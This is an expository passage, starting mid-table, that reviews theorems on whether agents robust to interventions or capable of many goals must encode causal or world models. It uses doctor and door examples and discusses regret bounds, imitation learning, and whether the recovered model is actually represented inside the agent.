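| Sleeping pill for 75%, anesthetic for 25% | 45% | 56% |

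In the first two rows, the best choice is to prescribe under either account. In the third, a doctor who knows that poor sleep causes pain withholds the painkiller, while one who believes the opposite prescribes it. To extract the doctor's model, we vary the share $q$ of patients who get the sleeping pill and find the point $q_{\text{crit}}$ where the decision switches. At that point exactly half the patients are in pain, so

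$$P(\text{pain} \mid do(\text{good sleep})) = \frac{1}{2\,q_{\text{crit}}}$$

A switch at 0.833 gives 60%, and a switch at 0.667 gives 75%. Repeating this with an intervention that guarantees poor sleep gives 90% or 75%. If the two results differ, sleep affects pain. Showing that pain affects sleep would require a task whose score also depends on sleep, as in Richens and Everitt's two-variable example.

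Imperfect decisions make the switching point harder to locate. If the doctor may fall short of the best expected score by 0.12, the same set of choices is good enough under both accounts for all these mixtures, so we can't tell from the choices which account is true. Richens and Everitt similarly warn that weak causal links may be impossible to recover from an agent with some regret.

### Reaching many goals

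The doctor makes one decision and never sees its consequences. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that act repeatedly in a fixed environment and receive different goals. The environment has finitely many states, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

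Suppose that for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$\left|\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) - P(s' \mid s, a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(s' \mid s, a)\,(1 - P(s' \mid s, a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. The robot must push it ten times, returning to the same spot after each attempt. Its first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most $r$ times or that it opens more than $r$ times. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect agent switches to the first goal when $r$ reaches seven. We can infer from this switch alone that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of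 the time. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the depth is 101, the formula limits the error for this door to about 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit is about 0.005, five times that probability. The agent may therefore have learned almost nothing about rare events, just as a predictor can ignore a rare rule with little loss.

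Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action even if we can't infer any useful limits on these probabilities from its choices. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. For example, an agent that picks the door more likely to open makes the same choice whether the two doors open 90% and 80% of the time or 9% and 8%.

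This result does not apply directly to next-step prediction. Log loss rewards a model for matching the probabilities, so a model that perfectly predicts what happens after each action has already learned those probabilities for the actions in its records. The result is more relevant to a clone that predicts only the expert's actions. Such a clone can match a shortsighted expert perfectly without any information about how likely those actions are to succeed.

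Success at many goals also requires less causal knowledge than success under many changes. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities don't generally determine how two variables affect each other at the same moment. For example, an agent could know how a patient's sleep and pain each night depend on the previous night's without knowing whether pain keeps the patient awake that same night.

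### Weaker conditions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't observe the whole state. In the version for random choices, $\delta$ must be below one half. The door example shows why. An agent that flips a coin between the two bets wins half the time whatever the door does, so it always has at least half the best possible chance of winning. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to succeed at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

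Both theorems limit an agent's worst result. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know: Selection Theorems for Robust Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, requires only low average regret. (A selection theorem derives an agent's internal structure from its performance.) Suppose an agent bets on whether an event will follow certain actions, and let $m$ be the distance of the event's probability from one half. If the agent makes the worse bet a fraction $w$ of the time, its regret, as a share of the best possible score, is

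$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}$$

For an event with a probability of 80%, regret is $0.75w$, where $w$ is the fraction of bets the agent gets wrong, so a regret of 3% means the agent bets wrongly 4% of the time. For a probability of 51%, regret is only about $0.04w$, so even an agent that always bets wrongly has a regret of about 4%. Low regret therefore guarantees knowledge only about events that are clearly likely or unlikely.

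Bets at even odds also can't distinguish an 80% chance from a 60% chance, because the best bet is the same for both. Recovering the probability requires the agent to compare the event with lotteries that have different chances of winning.

Nayebi's result about memory applies when the agent can't see everything. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with at least an 80% chance of winning. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must bet the same way after both, so its average regret on the pair is at least 37.5%. This limits what the agent's memory can leave out, but not how it stores the rest. The limit depends on the tests, because an agent loses nothing by confusing histories that no test requires it to tell apart.

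Knowing the exact probability of each outcome of every action still leaves some causal questions open. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. In both cases, half would recover if everyone took the drug, but a patient who took it and recovered would have recovered without it only in the first case. Nayebi proves that the probabilities recovered from an agent's choices don't generally determine such counterfactuals.

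An agent with a single goal needs to know much less about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much one learns from seeing its optimal policy. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ ways to assign one action to each state. If all possible transition probabilities are equally plausible beforehand, each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because relabeling the actions turns one policy into another. Learning which policy is optimal therefore leaves only $1/m^n$ of the possibilities, which amounts to

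$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits of information about an environment that has 1,900 independent probabilities.

### Applying the theorems to imitation

A low prediction error on an expert's records meets none of these premises. The records show what the expert did under the conditions and goals that arose, while the theorems require success after many changes, at many goals, or in every state. The doctor at the ordinary clinic prescribes a painkiller to everyone, whether the doctor believes poor sleep causes pain or the reverse. A clone that always predicts a painkiller has a log loss of zero and need not represent sleep.

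If a clone matched the expert after every relevant change, the theorem of Richens and Everitt could apply to it. Suppose the expert's regret is at most $\delta$ and, after each change, the clone disagrees with the expert at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. With scores between 0 and 1, each disagreement lowers the clone's score by at most 1, so its regret is at most $\delta + \epsilon$. The clone's choices then determine an approximate causal model for the same reason the expert's do.

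This argument requires the expert to be robust too. A perfect copy of a doctor who wrongly thinks pain causes poor sleep switches at 0.667, as the doctor does, and the model extracted from the copy contains the same mistake. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about goals. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, their method recovers that model, whether or not it is true. Matching an expert under many changes may therefore reveal more about the expert's beliefs than about the environment.

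Records from clinics with different mixtures of treatments could show which account is true, but more records from the ordinary clinic never could. If a doctor who knows the true effect withholds the painkiller when 80% of patients have had the sleeping pill and prescribes it when 85% have, good sleep must leave between 59% and 63% of patients in pain. Two well-chosen decisions can therefore reveal more about the effect of sleep than a million ordinary ones, although a clone could memorize both without learning the general rule.

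More broadly, Richens and Everitt conclude that if the training data fit two causal structures that call for different decisions after some change, no training method can guarantee good decisions under both. The missing information must come from elsewhere, such as a stronger assumption or another kind of record. For instance, a language model's training data might include a clinical trial of the sleeping pill, even if the clinic's records never mention one.

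*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that variety helps. The strength of the interventions in the demonstrations largely determined how well the learned models recovered causal mechanisms and predicted unfamiliar situations. Supplying the correct causal diagram had no direct effect on accuracy when the models could observe everything and had matched data, but it helped when they could observe only part of the environment or when its layout changed. The paper also describes learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensor readings as practically intractable when interventions are limited, so variety helps most when the records include the variables that matter.

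### Whether the agent represents the recovered model

A doctor could follow a written rule to prescribe the painkiller whenever more than five sixths of the patients have had the sleeping pill. Anyone who knows the scoring could calculate from this rule that 60% of patients remain in pain after good sleep, even if the doctor has never thought about how sleep affects pain. The person doing the calculation supplies the list of variables and the scoring, much as a complex decoder can supply part of what it appears to extract from a network.

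Richens and Everitt accurately describe a robust policy as informationally equivalent to a causal model, but this equivalence doesn't establish what happens inside the agent. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The policy that Harwood and colleagues analyze could be a table with one action for each of 20 states. A clone could copy the table from an expert and contain the same 46 bits about the environment without being able to predict anything.

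In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates in response to its senses. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for simple creatures and robots that appear to manage without a model. In their view, a model is partly something the observer attributes to a system, although the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

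The case for an internal model is stronger when an agent handles a wide range of changes. With ten yes-or-no variables, a table giving the probability of each variable for every setting of the other nine has 5,120 entries. If no variable has more than two direct causes, a causal network needs at most 40 probabilities. An agent with limited memory that succeeds across all these settings probably uses something closer to the network. This inference relies on the earlier argument from compression, and the theorems about behavior don't prove it. Confirming that the agent has such a model still requires looking inside it, which can also reveal a good model that tests of behavior miss because the agent plans poorly.

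### Whether any real system meets the conditions

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals however much experience they had, so there was no useful bound on their worst-case performance. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Nayebi's theorem about average regret helps explain this result. The conditions of the 2025 theorem are therefore stricter than necessary, at least in a small, fully observable environment.

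Other conditions are harder to relax. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so that it can repeat an action as often as a bet requires. Captured chess pieces don't return unless starting a new game counts as a move, and a doctor can't restore a patient who has died. The 2024 theorem doesn't need repeated attempts, but it requires good decisions after changes to every variable that affects the outcome. Richens and Everitt give the example of doctors, who must adapt to new wards without retraining, but even an excellent doctor has probably learned to handle only the combinations of disease and treatment that occur in practice.

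Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal structure, but their theorem doesn't establish how much. The theorem implies that an agent whose choices don't encode an accurate causal model must exceed the regret limit after at least one of the possible changes. That change might be a common one, such as a new ward, or one that never happens in practice.
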